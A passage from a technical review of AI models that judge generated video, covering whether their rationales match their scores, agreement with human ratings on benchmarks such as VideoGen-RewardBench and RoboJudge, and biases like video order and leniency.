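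*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a task closer to judging. Decisions followed from the rationale about seven points more often after fine-tuning on rationales than after GRPO on answers alone. VideoScore2's training ends with the kind of reinforcement learning that weakened the link between rationale and answer in the other models, so its scores may also follow less closely from its rationales. The size of the effect could be quite different for a judge, because a rationale that lists two minor flaws can reasonably support either a 3 or a 4.

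### Errors that more reasoning does not fix

A judge can also misread the frames it does receive. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions about text and still images that people find easy. A language model classed 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). These shares are approximate because a model assigned the causes, but a second model put the total for perception at 72%.

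Extra reasoning did little to reduce such errors. Kelly and colleagues asked four versions of each question and measured how often a model would answer all four correctly on every one of four attempts. When they lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its success rate fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3.1 points on vision tasks. A video judge that miscounts the fingers on a hand is therefore unlikely to correct the count by writing a longer rationale about the same frame.

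*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failed attempts at intuitive visual tasks to perception and 5% to abstract reasoning. The most common single cause, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue.

Even when a model perceives a detail correctly, its verdict may not reflect that. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that compare written answers about an image. They changed a visual detail in correct answers, such as a colour or the number of objects, while keeping the reasoning plausible. They then asked each judge to compare each correct answer with its altered version and, separately, asked it directly about the image.

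Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to rank the correct answer higher in 30.5% of cases. In 14.0% of cases it also got the direct question wrong, so it had probably misread the image. In the other 16.4% it answered the direct question correctly, so more than half of its errors came from failing to use something it could perceive. Park and colleagues trained another judge on answers with altered details, which made both types of error less common and reduced its total error from 23.5% to 14.3%.

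Choi, Kang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with video in *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge*. When asked which of two events came first, their model was right 64% of the time. When it scored statements one at a time, its scores favoured the correct order only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. In either format, it distinguished events that happened from events that didn't more than 90% of the time.

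The team then trained simple classifiers on the model's internal features. These detected the order of events more reliably than the model's scores did, and they became much less accurate when the team shuffled or removed the video frames. This means the features contained information from the video that barely affected the scores. Choi and colleagues tested written statements about videos, calculating scores from the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" without having it write a rationale. But the same problem could affect any judge that scores one generated video at a time, especially when the prompt describes several actions in a row. Asking such a judge what happened first might show that it can follow the events, but not that its score reflects their order.

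### Direct tests on video judges

Very few studies appear to directly test the rationales that judges of generated video write. Developers usually check the scores instead. *MME-CoF-Pro* (2026), for example, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge how well generated videos follow a sequence of reasoning steps. Ten people scored ten of the videos, and their scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the judge's. A sample this small gives only a rough estimate of agreement, and the study doesn't test the judge's explanations.

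Some projects use a language model to check the reasoning, but what it can verify depends on its input. *When Thinking Drifts* includes the visual evidence in the prompt, has the model judge whether the reasoning mentions relevant details, and uses the verdict as a reward. The model that assigns Video-R2's "video attention score" receives only the question and the response. It gives high marks for specific objects, positions and times, so convincing details that don't appear in the video could still earn full marks.

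Filters on training data have similar limits. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes a two-step method for judges of generated images. A model first writes a rationale with the human preference as a hint. The same model then reads the rationale without the hint, and the developers keep the rationale only if the model can recover the preference from it. This check ensures that the verdict follows from the text, but a false description of the winning image would pass as easily as a true one.

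*Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) generates training critiques with a prompt that gives the model the score and asks it to justify that score. For a 3 out of 4, the model must name a specific minor flaw, such as slight noise in a shadow, which could lead it to invent one. VideoScore2's developers also used a model to edit rationales to fit scores, without showing it any frames.

Research on judges of written answers offers a better way to test a judge's reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) measures whether those reasons match the ones people gave, separately from whether the judge's verdict is right. Its rankings of models were similar across two domains with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85). VideoScore2's annotators left comments on most of their scores, so researchers could try the same comparison with generated video. This would show when a judge gives the same score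 as people but for different reasons, though researchers would still need to check the video to see whether the judge's reasons were false.

Testing cause and effect requires changing the judge's input. If researchers removed the candle video from the opening example and the judge still described how the flame moved, it would be inventing details. They could also keep the video, edit the rationale so that the candle goes out, and have the judge produce only the score. If the score rose, it would depend at least partly on the text. If it stayed the same, the judge might be using the frames to correct the false sentence, or it might be ignoring the rationale. Repeating the edit without the video would help separate these explanations. The same test would be useful for DeScore, whose developers hid some rationales during training so that its scores would also draw on the frames.

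## How closely do the judges agree with people?

When people clearly prefer one of two videos, the best judges of 2025 and 2026 pick the same one about 75% to 80% of the time. They match people's exact scores much less often, and agreement can fall sharply on kinds of video that a judge's training did not cover. The figures depend on what people rated in each test and how the testers counted agreement.

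### The main test sets

GenAI-Bench has about 1,900 pairs of clips from ten early generators. The clips last 2 to 2.5 seconds and measure about 320 by 512 pixels. Its labels come from GenAI Arena, an open website where visitors compare outputs. The labels record only which video a person preferred overall.

VideoGen-RewardBench has more than 25,000 pairs of clips from 12 generators. The clips last 4 to 6 seconds and have resolutions of up to 576 by 1,024 pixels. For each pair, annotators separately judged visual quality, motion and match to the prompt, and also gave an overall preference. Liu and colleagues released it in January 2025, so its generators date from 2024 or earlier.

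Two other sets from early 2025 use scores. In MJ-Bench-Video, people rated videos 0, 1 or 2 on 28 detailed criteria in five categories, and testers also use it to compare pairs of videos. VideoPhy2 has about 3,400 test videos from seven generators. People scored each video from 1 to 5 for following the prompt and for obeying everyday physics.

EvalVerse, from May 2026, is aimed at professional film-making. People scored its videos from 1 to 5 on 16 qualities, such as lighting, pacing and whether characters keep the same appearance. The other four sets contain no videos from generators released after early 2025, so they provide little evidence about the subtler faults of newer generators.

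Two test sets from October 2026 cover different kinds of video. *VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses videos that AI agents made by writing code. *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses generated clips of robots and human hands handling objects.

The table gives a selection of results. "No ties" means that the testers left out pairs that people called equal.

| Judge | Test and protocol | Agreement | Date of test |
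|---|---|---|---|
| VR-Thinker | GenAI-Bench, overall choice, no ties | 82.3% | Oct 2025 |
| VR-Thinker | VideoGen-RewardBench, overall choice, no ties | 80.5% | Oct 2025 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | VideoGen-RewardBench, overall choice, no ties | 79.1% | Oct 2025 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | VideoGen-RewardBench, match to prompt, no ties | 58.2% | May 2026 |
| DeScore | VideoGen-RewardBench, match to prompt, no ties | 76.8% | May 2026 |
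| VideoScore2 | MJ-Bench-Video, exact score, three levels | 65.8% | Sept 2025 |
| VideoScore2 | VideoPhy2, exact score, five levels | 33.6% | Sept 2025 |
| RewardVerse | EvalVerse, average PLCC over 16 qualities | 0.53 | Sept 2026 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | RoboJudge, PLCC on physical plausibility | 0.61 | Oct 2026 |
| Three panels of 2026 models, averaged | VibeVideoBench, choice between two videos, no ties | 73.3% | Oct 2026 |

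Percentages from different protocols are not comparable. VideoScore2's accuracy is about twice as high on MJ-Bench-Video as on VideoPhy2, but MJ-Bench-Video uses a three-level scale, on which a random guess is right a third of the time, while VideoPhy2 uses a five-level scale, on which it is right a fifth of the time.

An average can also hide large differences between qualities. *RewardVerse* reports that VideoScore2 has a PLCC on EvalVerse of 0.70 for the realism of materials and textures but only 0.25 for consistency. If the roughly 1,000 test videos are spread evenly across the qualities, each has about 60. With 60 videos, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value between about 0.3 and 0.7.

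### Why one judge has two scores

UnifiedReward-Think appears twice for VideoGen-RewardBench, at 79.1% and 58.2%. The first figure comes from *VR-Thinker* and the second from Wang and colleagues, the developers of DeScore. Both papers tested five of the same judges on two of the same benchmarks, leaving out ties:

| Judge | GenAI-Bench, Oct 2025 | GenAI-Bench, May 2026 | VideoGen-RewardBench, Oct 2025 | VideoGen-RewardBench, May 2026 |
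|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 70.9% | 72.0% | 50.2% | 50.3% |
| VideoReward | 73.1% | 72.8% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| VisionReward | 72.7% | 72.4% | 68.4% | 61.1% |
| UnifiedReward | 76.8% | 68.6% | 78.6% | 56.4% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 80.4% | 70.9% | 79.1% | 58.2% |

One cause is the choice of human labels. VR-Thinker's developers compared each judge's overall choice with people's overall preference. DeScore assesses only how well a video matches its prompt, so Wang and colleagues used human labels for prompt matching. They took a separate prompt-matching score from the judges that offer one, but they appear to have used UnifiedReward-Think's overall choice. If people prefer a better-looking video overall to one that follows the prompt more closely, a judge that picks the better-looking video is right under VR-Thinker's protocol and wrong under DeScore's.

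The choice of labels cannot explain the whole gap, because GenAI-Bench has only overall preferences, and UnifiedReward-Think still lost 9.5 points there. UnifiedReward lost 8.2. The other three judges scored within about a point of their earlier results, so the benchmark itself probably did not change. The two teams may have used different versions of the UnifiedReward models, different instructions or different numbers of frames. If such differences lowered UnifiedReward-Think's score by about as much on VideoGen-RewardBench, they would account for nearly half of its 21-point gap, and the choice of labels would account for the rest.

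RewardVerse also lists 58.2% for UnifiedReward-Think, explicitly under text alignment. This is probably not a second measurement, because RewardVerse's text-alignment figures for six older judges match those of Wang and colleagues to three decimal places, both with and without ties.

The treatment of ties can change a result even more. On VideoGen-RewardBench with ties included, VideoScore reached 41.9% in VR-Thinker's tests but only 16.8% in He and colleagues' tests, although the two teams may have tested different versions. VideoScore's scores tend to be close together, so He and colleagues' 5% threshold for ties would count many of its correct preferences as ties.

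Ties can matter even when testers leave out the pairs that people called equal, because a judge may still give both videos the same score. RewardVerse reports that UnifiedReward was right on 39.4% of the visual-quality pairs that people hadn't called equal, although guessing would get 50%. The most likely explanation is that equal scores from the judge counted as errors. A judge that often gives both videos the same whole-number score could then fall below 50% even if it usually agreed with people when its scores differed.

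Overlap between a judge's training data and the benchmark affects comparisons between judges. VideoReward and VR-Thinker both learned from 182,000 comparisons that Liu and colleagues collected alongside VideoGen-RewardBench. RewardVerse therefore treats VideoReward as an upper bound rather than an ordinary competitor. Even if none of the test videos were in the training set, a judge trained on it has learned what these annotators meant by good motion or a good match to the prompt.

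VR-Thinker was also trained on 8,700 examples from the MJ-Bench-Video training set. It beats UnifiedReward-Think by 3.7 points on that benchmark's test set, but by only 1.9 points on GenAI-Bench, which was not in its training data. The smaller lead is probably a better estimate of the difference between the two judges on unfamiliar videos.

### How much do people agree with one another?

A judge can't match human labels perfectly if people disagree about the same video. The two small trials with VideoScore2's annotators give some idea of how much they do. The table breaks down, by trial, how often all their scores for a video fell within one point of each other:

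| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 93% | 97% |
| Match to the prompt | 93% | 80% |
| Physical plausibility | 83% | 80% |

Agreement on prompt matching fell by 13 points between trials, a difference of four videos. With 30 videos, a result of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 90%. The team also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.91 to 0.92 for visual quality and 0.78 to 0.83 for the other two criteria. These annotators had trained together on worked examples, so untrained viewers would probably agree less.

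VideoScore2's score for physical plausibility was within one point of the human label on 88% of test videos. The annotators' agreement with each other was lower, at 80% to 83%, but it was measured more strictly, since all their scores for a video had to be within one point of each other. The judge had to be close to only one number per video, which is much easier. If three people give a video 2, 3 and 4, they don't count as agreeing, but a judge that answers 3 is within one point of each of them.

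"Within one point" is also a generous standard on a five-point scale. Random guesses meet it 52% of the time if the human scores are spread evenly. A judge that always answers 3 meets it for every video that people scored 2, 3 or 4, so it would reach 90% if a tenth of the videos received a 1 or a 5.

Counting how often a judge comes within one point of the human score can rank judges in the wrong order. On VideoScore2's test set, DeQA-Score, a model for rating still images, came within one point 81% of the time, compared with 68% for UnifiedReward. Yet UnifiedReward's scores correlated more strongly with the human ones, with an average Pearson correlation (PLCC) of 0.52 against 0.33. DeQA-Score may have come within one point more often because its scores stayed nearer the middle of the scale. VideoScore2 was within one point 91% of the time but matched the exact score only 44% of the time.

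For choices between two videos, the ceiling depends on how many people's votes stand behind each label. Suppose each rater picks the video that most people would prefer with probability q, independently of the others. Two raters then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

VideoRM cites earlier work in which qualified annotators agreed about 70% of the time. Under this formula, that corresponds to a q of about 0.82, so a perfect judge, which always picked the majority's favourite, would match a single rater's label about 82% of the time. This is higher than the 70% agreement between two people because only the rater would make mistakes.

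This ceiling is only a rough guide, since some pairs are much harder to judge than others. Leaving out ties raises it by removing many of the hardest pairs, and combining several votes into one label raises it by removing some individual errors. But a judge that agrees with about 80% of single votes may have little room to improve, and a small lead over it might not mean much.

### Ranking systems and judging single videos

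VibeVideoBench provides the clearest comparison of these two tasks. Diao and colleagues gave nine AI agents 239 tasks, such as making a lesson, an animated chart or a game sequence. Each agent had an hour to produce a finished video with sound by writing code, without using a video generator. The videos run from eight seconds to 15 minutes, so the judges had to check details such as formulas and narration that short generated clips rarely contain.

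Three panels of recent models scored each video from 1 to 5 on visual quality, aesthetics, content, timing and sound. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash each formed a panel alone and watched the whole video with its soundtrack. In the third panel, GPT-5.6 Sol judged sampled frames and Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash judged the sound. Separately, people watched pairs of videos made for the same task, without knowing which agents had made them, and chose the better one, a tie or "both bad".

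The first column below shows how well each panel's ranking of the nine agents correlates with people's (SRCC). The second gives the panel's accuracy on pairs where people preferred one video and the panel scored the two differently. The last column, calculated from the two before it, counts the panel's ties as misses.

| Panel | Ranking of agents | Accuracy on untied pairs | Pairs the panel tied | Human choices reproduced |
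|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.98 | 70.5% | 18% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.80 | 73.3% | 46% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 0.90 | 69.6% | 14% | 60% |
| Average of the three | 0.98 | 73.3% | 6% | 69% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate single panel only when ties were excluded. It gave the same score to both videos in nearly half of the pairs where people had a preference. Averaging the panels' scores helped mainly by breaking ties, since the average was no more accurate on untied pairs than Gemini 3.8 Flash alone.

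The averaged scores ranked the nine agents in the same order as people did, except that the last two were swapped. They did much worse on individual pairs, especially close ones. People preferred the higher-scoring video in 86% of pairs whose averages differed by at least half a point, but in only 63% of pairs whose averages differed by less than 0.2 points. About a third of all pairs were that close.

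Random mistakes on single videos largely cancel out when a judge ranks systems. Suppose one agent is slightly better than another on every task, and a judge picks the better agent's video only 55% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the better agent will still win a majority of 239 comparisons about 94% of the time. If the judge is right 63% of the time, the better agent will almost always win the majority.

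But Diao and colleagues also found that the judges' errors consistently favoured some agents and penalised others. People chose GPT-5.6 Sol's videos 16 percentage points less often than the judges did, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 11 points more often. Nearly a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's playable videos had no soundtrack. The judges penalised this mainly in their score for sound, which was one of five, whereas people may have thought a silent video was worse overall.

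The judges gave GPT-5.6 Sol and another agent, GLM-5.3-Flash, almost identical average scores, 3.735 and 3.736. But the two agents' Elo ratings from the human comparisons were 200 points apart, which implies that people would choose GLM-5.3-Flash's video about three times out of four. The rank correlation of 0.98 doesn't reflect the size of this error, because it depends only on the order of the agents, and the judges put these two in the right order.

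The human ranking also covers only nine agents, with wide gaps between some of them. A developer comparing two versions of the same generator has a harder task, because the versions may differ by less than any two agents in this test.

The panels did not agree with one another on individual videos much more than they agreed with people. They ranked two videos for the same task in the same order 66% to 70% of the time, and their overall scores correlated at only 0.44 to 0.50. On the benchmark's detailed checklist, they gave the same verdict 91% to 95% of the time, but chance alone would have produced agreement of roughly 82% to 88% because most items passed.

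The judges also failed to identify pairs in which people considered both videos bad. They gave these videos an average score of 3.81, the same as the others. Diao and colleagues conclude that judges can rank systems over hundreds of tasks, but that verdicts on single videos, including rewards for training, need to be backed by large score gaps, agreement among several panels or human checks.

### Robots and human hands

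Robot developers use generated video to predict what will happen when a robot acts. Even a sharp clip is useless for this if the gripper passes through a cup. Ma and colleagues collected 800 robot clips from ten video generators and had people score each from 1 to 5 for physical plausibility and for how well the robot carried out the instruction. The 20 annotators first practised on four sets of 100 videos. One annotator then scored each test clip, another reviewed it, and an expert settled the final score.

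The table shows results for some of the 30 judges tested. Mean squared error is the average squared difference from the human scores, so large mistakes count heavily.

| Judge and year | PLCC, physical plausibility | PLCC, instruction | Exact score, physical | Mean squared error, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore2 (2025) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 31% | 1.46 |
| PhyJudge-9B (2026) | 0.42 | 0.59 | 31% | 1.43 |
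| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 0.50 | 0.72 | 37% | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 0.49 | 0.73 | 33% | 1.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 34% | 1.28 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (2026) | 0.61 | 0.71 | 25% | 1.95 |
| RoboJudge-9B (2026) | 0.65 | 0.78 | 43% | 0.81 |

VideoScore2's advantage over general models did not carry over to these clips. On its own test set in September 2025, its PLCC was between 0.53 and 0.63 on the three qualities, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged between 0.18 and 0.26. On the robot clips, VideoScore2 fell to about 0.2 and the newer general models did far better. Progress in those models explains some of the reversal, but not VideoScore2's own drop. In one example, it credited a clip with completing a task although the refrigerator door stayed closed.

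Two other specialised judges did even worse on physical plausibility. The judge released with VideoPhy2 had a correlation of 0.15, and VideoCon, from 2024, had 0.10. VideoPhy2 was designed to test everyday physics, but Ma and colleagues found that only 11 of its roughly 3,400 test videos show the kind of manipulation their benchmark covers. PhyJudge-9B did much better, so specialised judges trained on general video do not always fail on robots.

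Newer general models were not always better. GPT-5.5 was no better than GPT-5.2 on physical plausibility. Giving it more frames did not help, as its correlation over both qualities was 0.62 at two, four and eight frames per second. In one clip, it missed duplicated stickers and extra hands that a viewer could see in a single frame.

Among the general models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest correlation with people's scores for physical plausibility, but it matched those scores exactly only 25% of the time because it was poorly calibrated. A judge that gave every clip a 3 would have had a mean squared error of about 1.35 for physical plausibility, calculated from the error that Ma and colleagues report for random guessing. That is lower than the error of Gemini 3.7 Flash or VideoScore2, but Gemini's scores would still help rank clips, which identical scores can't do.

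RoboJudge-9B, the team's own judge, had the best results after training on about 12,000 videos. The test favored it, because the same group of annotators worked on the training and test labels, and the ten generators behind the test clips also supplied training videos, although the source clips were different. Its lead over Gemini 3.7 Flash was statistically clear for following instructions and for the two qualities combined, but the team does not claim a clear lead for physical plausibility alone.

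Training improved RoboJudge-9B's agreement with people on videos other than robot clips. On VideoPhy2, its correlation with human scores for physics was 0.35, compared with 0.18 for the model it started from. This is still a weak correlation, and much lower than its 0.65 on robot clips.

### Video with sound

In *Omni-Judge*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that processes text, video and sound together can judge clips with a soundtrack. They generated a video for each of 300 prompts from real users with OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3. Six PhD students scored the clips from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including sound quality and whether the sounds fit the picture and were synchronised with it.

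For each quality, the judge received a separate instruction and only the inputs it needed. To judge the aesthetics of the sound, for example, it received the soundtrack but not the video or the prompt. Overall, it agreed with people about as well as older automatic measures did. Agreement was strongest on questions of meaning, such as whether the sound or the picture fitted the prompt. It was weaker on video quality and synchronisation, and Liang and colleagues attribute this to the judge being given too few frames per second. A judge can recognise typing sounds and a keyboard from a few frames, but it needs many more to tell whether each click coincides with a keystroke.

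These results may somewhat overstate how closely the judge agrees with people, because the team wrote its instructions after analysing the human ratings. When they found that raters liked melodious music and clear speech, they told the judge to prefer those qualities. A fairer test would use new clips and raters whose ratings had no influence on the instructions.

The ratings also show that when a generator is strong, a judge can agree with people often without being able to tell a good clip from a poor one. Sora 2 averaged 4.73 out of 5 for matching its prompts, so at least 73% of those ratings must have been 5s, and a judge that gave every clip a 5 would agree exactly with all of those. Synchronisation is a better test because the averages were lower, at 3.41 for Sora 2 and 3.60 for Veo 3, but it is also one of the qualities this judge was weakest on.

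## What biases do the judges show?

A judge is biased when its errors are consistently in the same direction, so averaging more verdicts obtained the same way doesn't remove the bias. Developers have to either change how they obtain the verdicts, for example by swapping the order of the videos, or measure the bias against human ratings and subtract it.

Much of the evidence on bias comes from general models that researchers prompted to judge without further training. Training can change a bias considerably, so these results may not hold for trained judges such as VideoScore2.

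### The order of the videos

Position bias is a tendency to prefer a video because of the order in which the pair is shown. To measure it, researchers show a judge each pair in both orders and count how often the verdict changes. *RewardVerse* reports such a test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had not been trained as a judge. Swapping the videos changed its choice in 38 of 48 pairs (79%), and in 27 (56%) when the prompt included a rubric.

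A model that guessed at random would change its choice half the time. The 79% rate is well above that, so without a rubric the model was often choosing based on position rather than the videos themselves. The 56% rate is harder to interpret because, with 48 pairs, it can't be distinguished from random guessing. The rubric may have reduced position bias without making the model much better at telling the videos apart.

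Elsewhere, the same paper gives the same model, also prompted with a rubric, a perfect score for choosing the better video in 30 pairs. The two results are hard to reconcile. When a verdict changes with the order, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so

accuracy over both orders ≤ 1 − (share of changed verdicts) / 2.

With 56% of verdicts changing, accuracy can't exceed 72%. At that rate, the chance of getting all 30 pairs right is about one in 20,000. The paper doesn't state which video came first in the 30 pairs. If it was always the preferred one, a model that favours the first position would get a perfect score without comparing the videos. Or the 30 pairs may have been easier, since they concerned only visual quality, while the 48 pairs covered 16 qualities with three pairs each.

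Trained judges can do much better. In *AesRM*, Han, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained two judges of video aesthetics on the choices of art experts, who compared clips from four generators on colour and lighting, visual fidelity, and camera work. The team first taught InternVL 3.5 to recognise basic features of still images, such as overexposure or a centred composition, then trained it to compare videos, and finally applied GRPO. One judge only picks the better video on each dimension, while the other first writes its reasoning on 15 criteria. The table shows how often swapping the order of the videos changed each judge's preference, with UniRM, a general reward model, included for comparison.

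| Judge | AesVideo-Bench (the team's own test) | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| AesRM without reasoning | 16.4% | 10.5% |
| AesRM with reasoning | 21.1% | 10.8% |
| UniRM | 29.9% | 10.4% |

The reasoning version of AesRM had a rate of at least 20% on Han and colleagues' own benchmark, although they describe AesRM's rates as consistently below 20%. It was slightly more accurate there than the version without reasoning (69.4% against 68.9%), but the order of the videos affected it more often. Writing out reasons for 15 criteria evidently did not protect it from position bias. Video order affected all three judges less often on GenAI-Bench, perhaps because clips from its early generators differ more obviously in quality.

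Training AesRM on basic features lowered its position bias by about six percentage points. A model that can recognise overexposure can base its choice on that instead of on position.

Training as a judge does not always have this effect. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of written answers to questions about videos, and measured the gap between how often a judge picked the first answer and how often it picked the second. A later version of UnifiedReward-Think had a gap of 48 percentage points with two votes per pair, so it picked one position about three times out of four. Eight votes reduced the gap only to 36 points. The paper's own generative judge, trained with GRPO on answers about videos and images, had a gap of 23 points with two votes, compared with 37 for the model it started from. The bias could be larger or smaller when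 the same judges compare generated videos instead of written answers.

### Judging in both orders

The usual correction is to judge every pair twice, once in each order, and average the verdicts. Results from Ogata, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *MEDit-Bench*, show what this removes and what it leaves. The benchmark uses cuts of existing footage instead of generated video. Professional editors shortened 60 long videos to convey messages such as "The revenge of the white rabbit", and AI models chose cuts for the same messages. A general Gemini model, prompted but not trained for the task, then compared the professional edits with those of the AI models. The order of the videos shifted the win rates of every model tested. For edits by Gemini 3 Pro, the results were:

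| Judge's choice | Human edit first | Human edit second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human edit | 55.6% | 20.2% | 37.9% |
| AI edit | 44.4% | 79.8% | 62.1% |

Suppose that the content of the human edit changes its win rate by c points from an even 50%, and that coming first adds p points while coming second subtracts p. Then

50 + c + p = 55.6 and 50 + c − p = 20.2.

Adding the equations gives c = −12.1, and subtracting them gives p = 17.7, so the effect of coming first was larger than the effect of the difference in content. Averaging the two orders cancels p and leaves 50 + c, or 37.9%.

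In repeated runs with a fixed order, the judge's verdicts agreed 83% to 87% of the time. A majority vote over those runs would have kept the effect of position and made the result look more certain than it was.

The corrected result is also further from human opinion. People preferred the human edits 56.7% of the time. The judge preferred them 55.6% of the time when it saw them first, but this close match was a coincidence. The advantage of coming first had hidden the judge's preference for the AI edits, which averaging exposed but could not correct. Even with the human edit first, the judge agreed with people on only 59.9% of individual comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. The 56.7% figure may also include an order effect, because the evaluators always saw the human edit as Video A.

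Averaging also can't recover a preference from a pair on which the judge contradicts itself. Each video gets one vote, and the result is a tie. If AesRM's reasoning version is right 69.4% of the time when the order is random, and 21.1% of its verdicts change with the order, then its accuracy on the remaining pairs is

(0.694 − 0.211/2) / (1 − 0.211) = 0.75.

So about a quarter of its consistent verdicts would still be wrong. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a rubric, more than half of all pairs would be ties, which would give a generator little to learn from.

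A stricter rule counts a win only if a video wins in both orders. Ogata and colleagues say they used this rule for their main results, in which an edit made of randomly chosen cuts still beats the professional one 16.7% of the time. In the same results, Gemini 3 Pro's edits win 72.8% of the time. The verdicts in the table can't produce that rate, because edits that win 44.4% of the time in one order can't win in both orders more often than that. The paper names different Gemini versions as the judge in different places, which may explain the discrepancy.

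Scoring each video separately avoids position bias, which is partly why RewardVerse uses this method. RewardDance always puts the reference first, so position bias doesn't change the ranking of outputs if it adds the same amount to the log-odds of "yes" for each one.

### Lenient and strict judges

Judges that score one video at a time can still be too generous or too harsh. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 general models prompted to find physics violations in generated videos. Each model listed the errors it noticed. Gemini 2.5 Pro grouped these into categories and kept revisions that improved agreement with people. The model then scored each error type's severity from 0 to 5, and the team tested the results on 100 new videos from VideoPhy2.

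Cao and colleagues split the judges into the eight that reported the most error and the eight that reported the least. After the scores were fitted to human ratings, the two groups agreed with people about equally well on average. Within the more generous group, rank correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.16 to 0.42. (The paper calls this group "strict" and the other "lenient", the reverse of their usual meanings.) The harsher judges left wider gaps between the scores of the worst and best videos, but that doesn't mean they ranked the videos in between correctly.

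Each judge scored its own list of errors, which weakens the comparison. A judge whose list contains common errors will appear harsher than one whose list contains rare ones, even if both use the scale the same way. The team also excluded two models that were too lenient to be useful. LLaVA-OneVision-7B gave every clip an error score of zero, and InternVL3-8B reported no errors in any video.

A judge that is equally lenient toward every video doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score, but leniency matters when different judges score different videos. If a lenient judge adds 0.8 to a video worth 3.5 and a harsh one subtracts 0.5 from a video worth 4.0, the worse video scores higher, 4.3 to 3.5.

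Leniency that varies with the aspect being judged is harder to correct than uniform leniency. In RewardVerse's tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted with a rubric and scored with the probability-weighted mean, rated videos 0.77 points too high on average. But the error was +1.68 for the pacing of camera movement, +1.64 for the consistency of characters between frames and −0.23 for editing rhythm. Subtracting 0.77 from every score would leave pacing scores 0.91 points too high and editing rhythm scores 1 point too low.

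The paper concludes that untrained models overlook faults that develop over time but judge simpler visual qualities well. The individual results only partly support this. Rhythm had the smallest error of the three even though it concerns the timing of cuts, while the appearance of characters had an error of +1.48. With only 15 videos for each quality, some of the differences may be due to chance.

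Trained judges also differ in severity. When RewardVerse's developers converted six models' scores to a five-point scale, VideoReward and the original VideoScore mostly gave low scores, while VideoScore2 and VisionReward gave many scores near the top. The conversion may explain part of the difference, since the models' original scales differed.

### Missing the main fault

A judge can describe many small details correctly and still miss the fault that a viewer notices first. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *UniVBench*, from a test with a reference image. They prompted their judge, ByteDance's general model Seed 1.6, to check each shot against 21 features. In a clip of someone slicing a cucumber, it reported that the skin was too smooth and lacked the reference's wrinkles and white dots. A human evaluator instead noticed that the person was cutting the cucumber sideways,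 which didn't match the slices already on the board.

This single case doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. The team reports nearly 85% average agreement between the system and human experts on a tenth of the data. But agreement on a long checklist can be high even when the judge misses the item that matters most to viewers.

Equal weighting can also make a judge's score understate a serious fault, even when the judge detects it. This can happen in UnifiedReward-Think's totals. UniVBench's overall result is close to a plain average of eight categories, so a clip that fails completely on action but is otherwise perfect would still get about 87.5%.

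Naming more kinds of fault doesn't make a judge more accurate. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.6V, both in reasoning mode, each listed errors covering 18 of 24 physical concepts, but their rank correlations with human ratings were 0.48 and 0.16 respectively.

Many of the lists also omitted the same concepts. Momentum appeared in 15 of the 16, but impenetrability, the rule that solid objects don't pass through one another, appeared in only five. Buoyancy and surface tension appeared in two each. If most judges overlook the same fault, combining their verdicts won't reveal it. Some concepts may be missing because few of the sample videos involved them, but this is less likely to explain the omission of impenetrability, since most scenes contain solid objects.

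Judges sometimes make the opposite mistake and report a serious fault that isn't there. Han and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the experts' verdicts and brief reasons, and asked it to expand them into rationales for training AesRM. To justify a low verdict on colour, it described severe colour artifacts in a video that looked normal. They found that poor rationales made the trained judge more likely to report nonexistent faults too.

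To reduce such errors, they collected several rationales for each pair and, for each criterion, chose one whose wording was close to the others. The chosen scores also had to add up to the expert's verdict. Accuracy on AesVideo-Bench rose from 65.5% to 66.6%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Like MSRL's majority vote, the method can remove occasional errors but not those the teacher repeats every time.

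### Polished pictures and long rationales

A sharp, well-lit clip might also receive higher marks for qualities that have nothing to do with its appearance. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which one overall impression colours every separate rating. Cao and colleagues guarded against it when they revised their judges' lists of errors. They scored each list with

J = ρ(all categories) + [ρ(all categories) − ρ(average only)],

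where ρ is the rank correlation with human ratings. The first term uses the separate category scores, and the part in brackets shows how much they add to a single average. If one list reaches 0.42 with or without separate categories, J is 0.42. Another list that reaches 0.40 with them and 0.35 without gets 0.45, so the team would choose it despite its slightly lower correlation.

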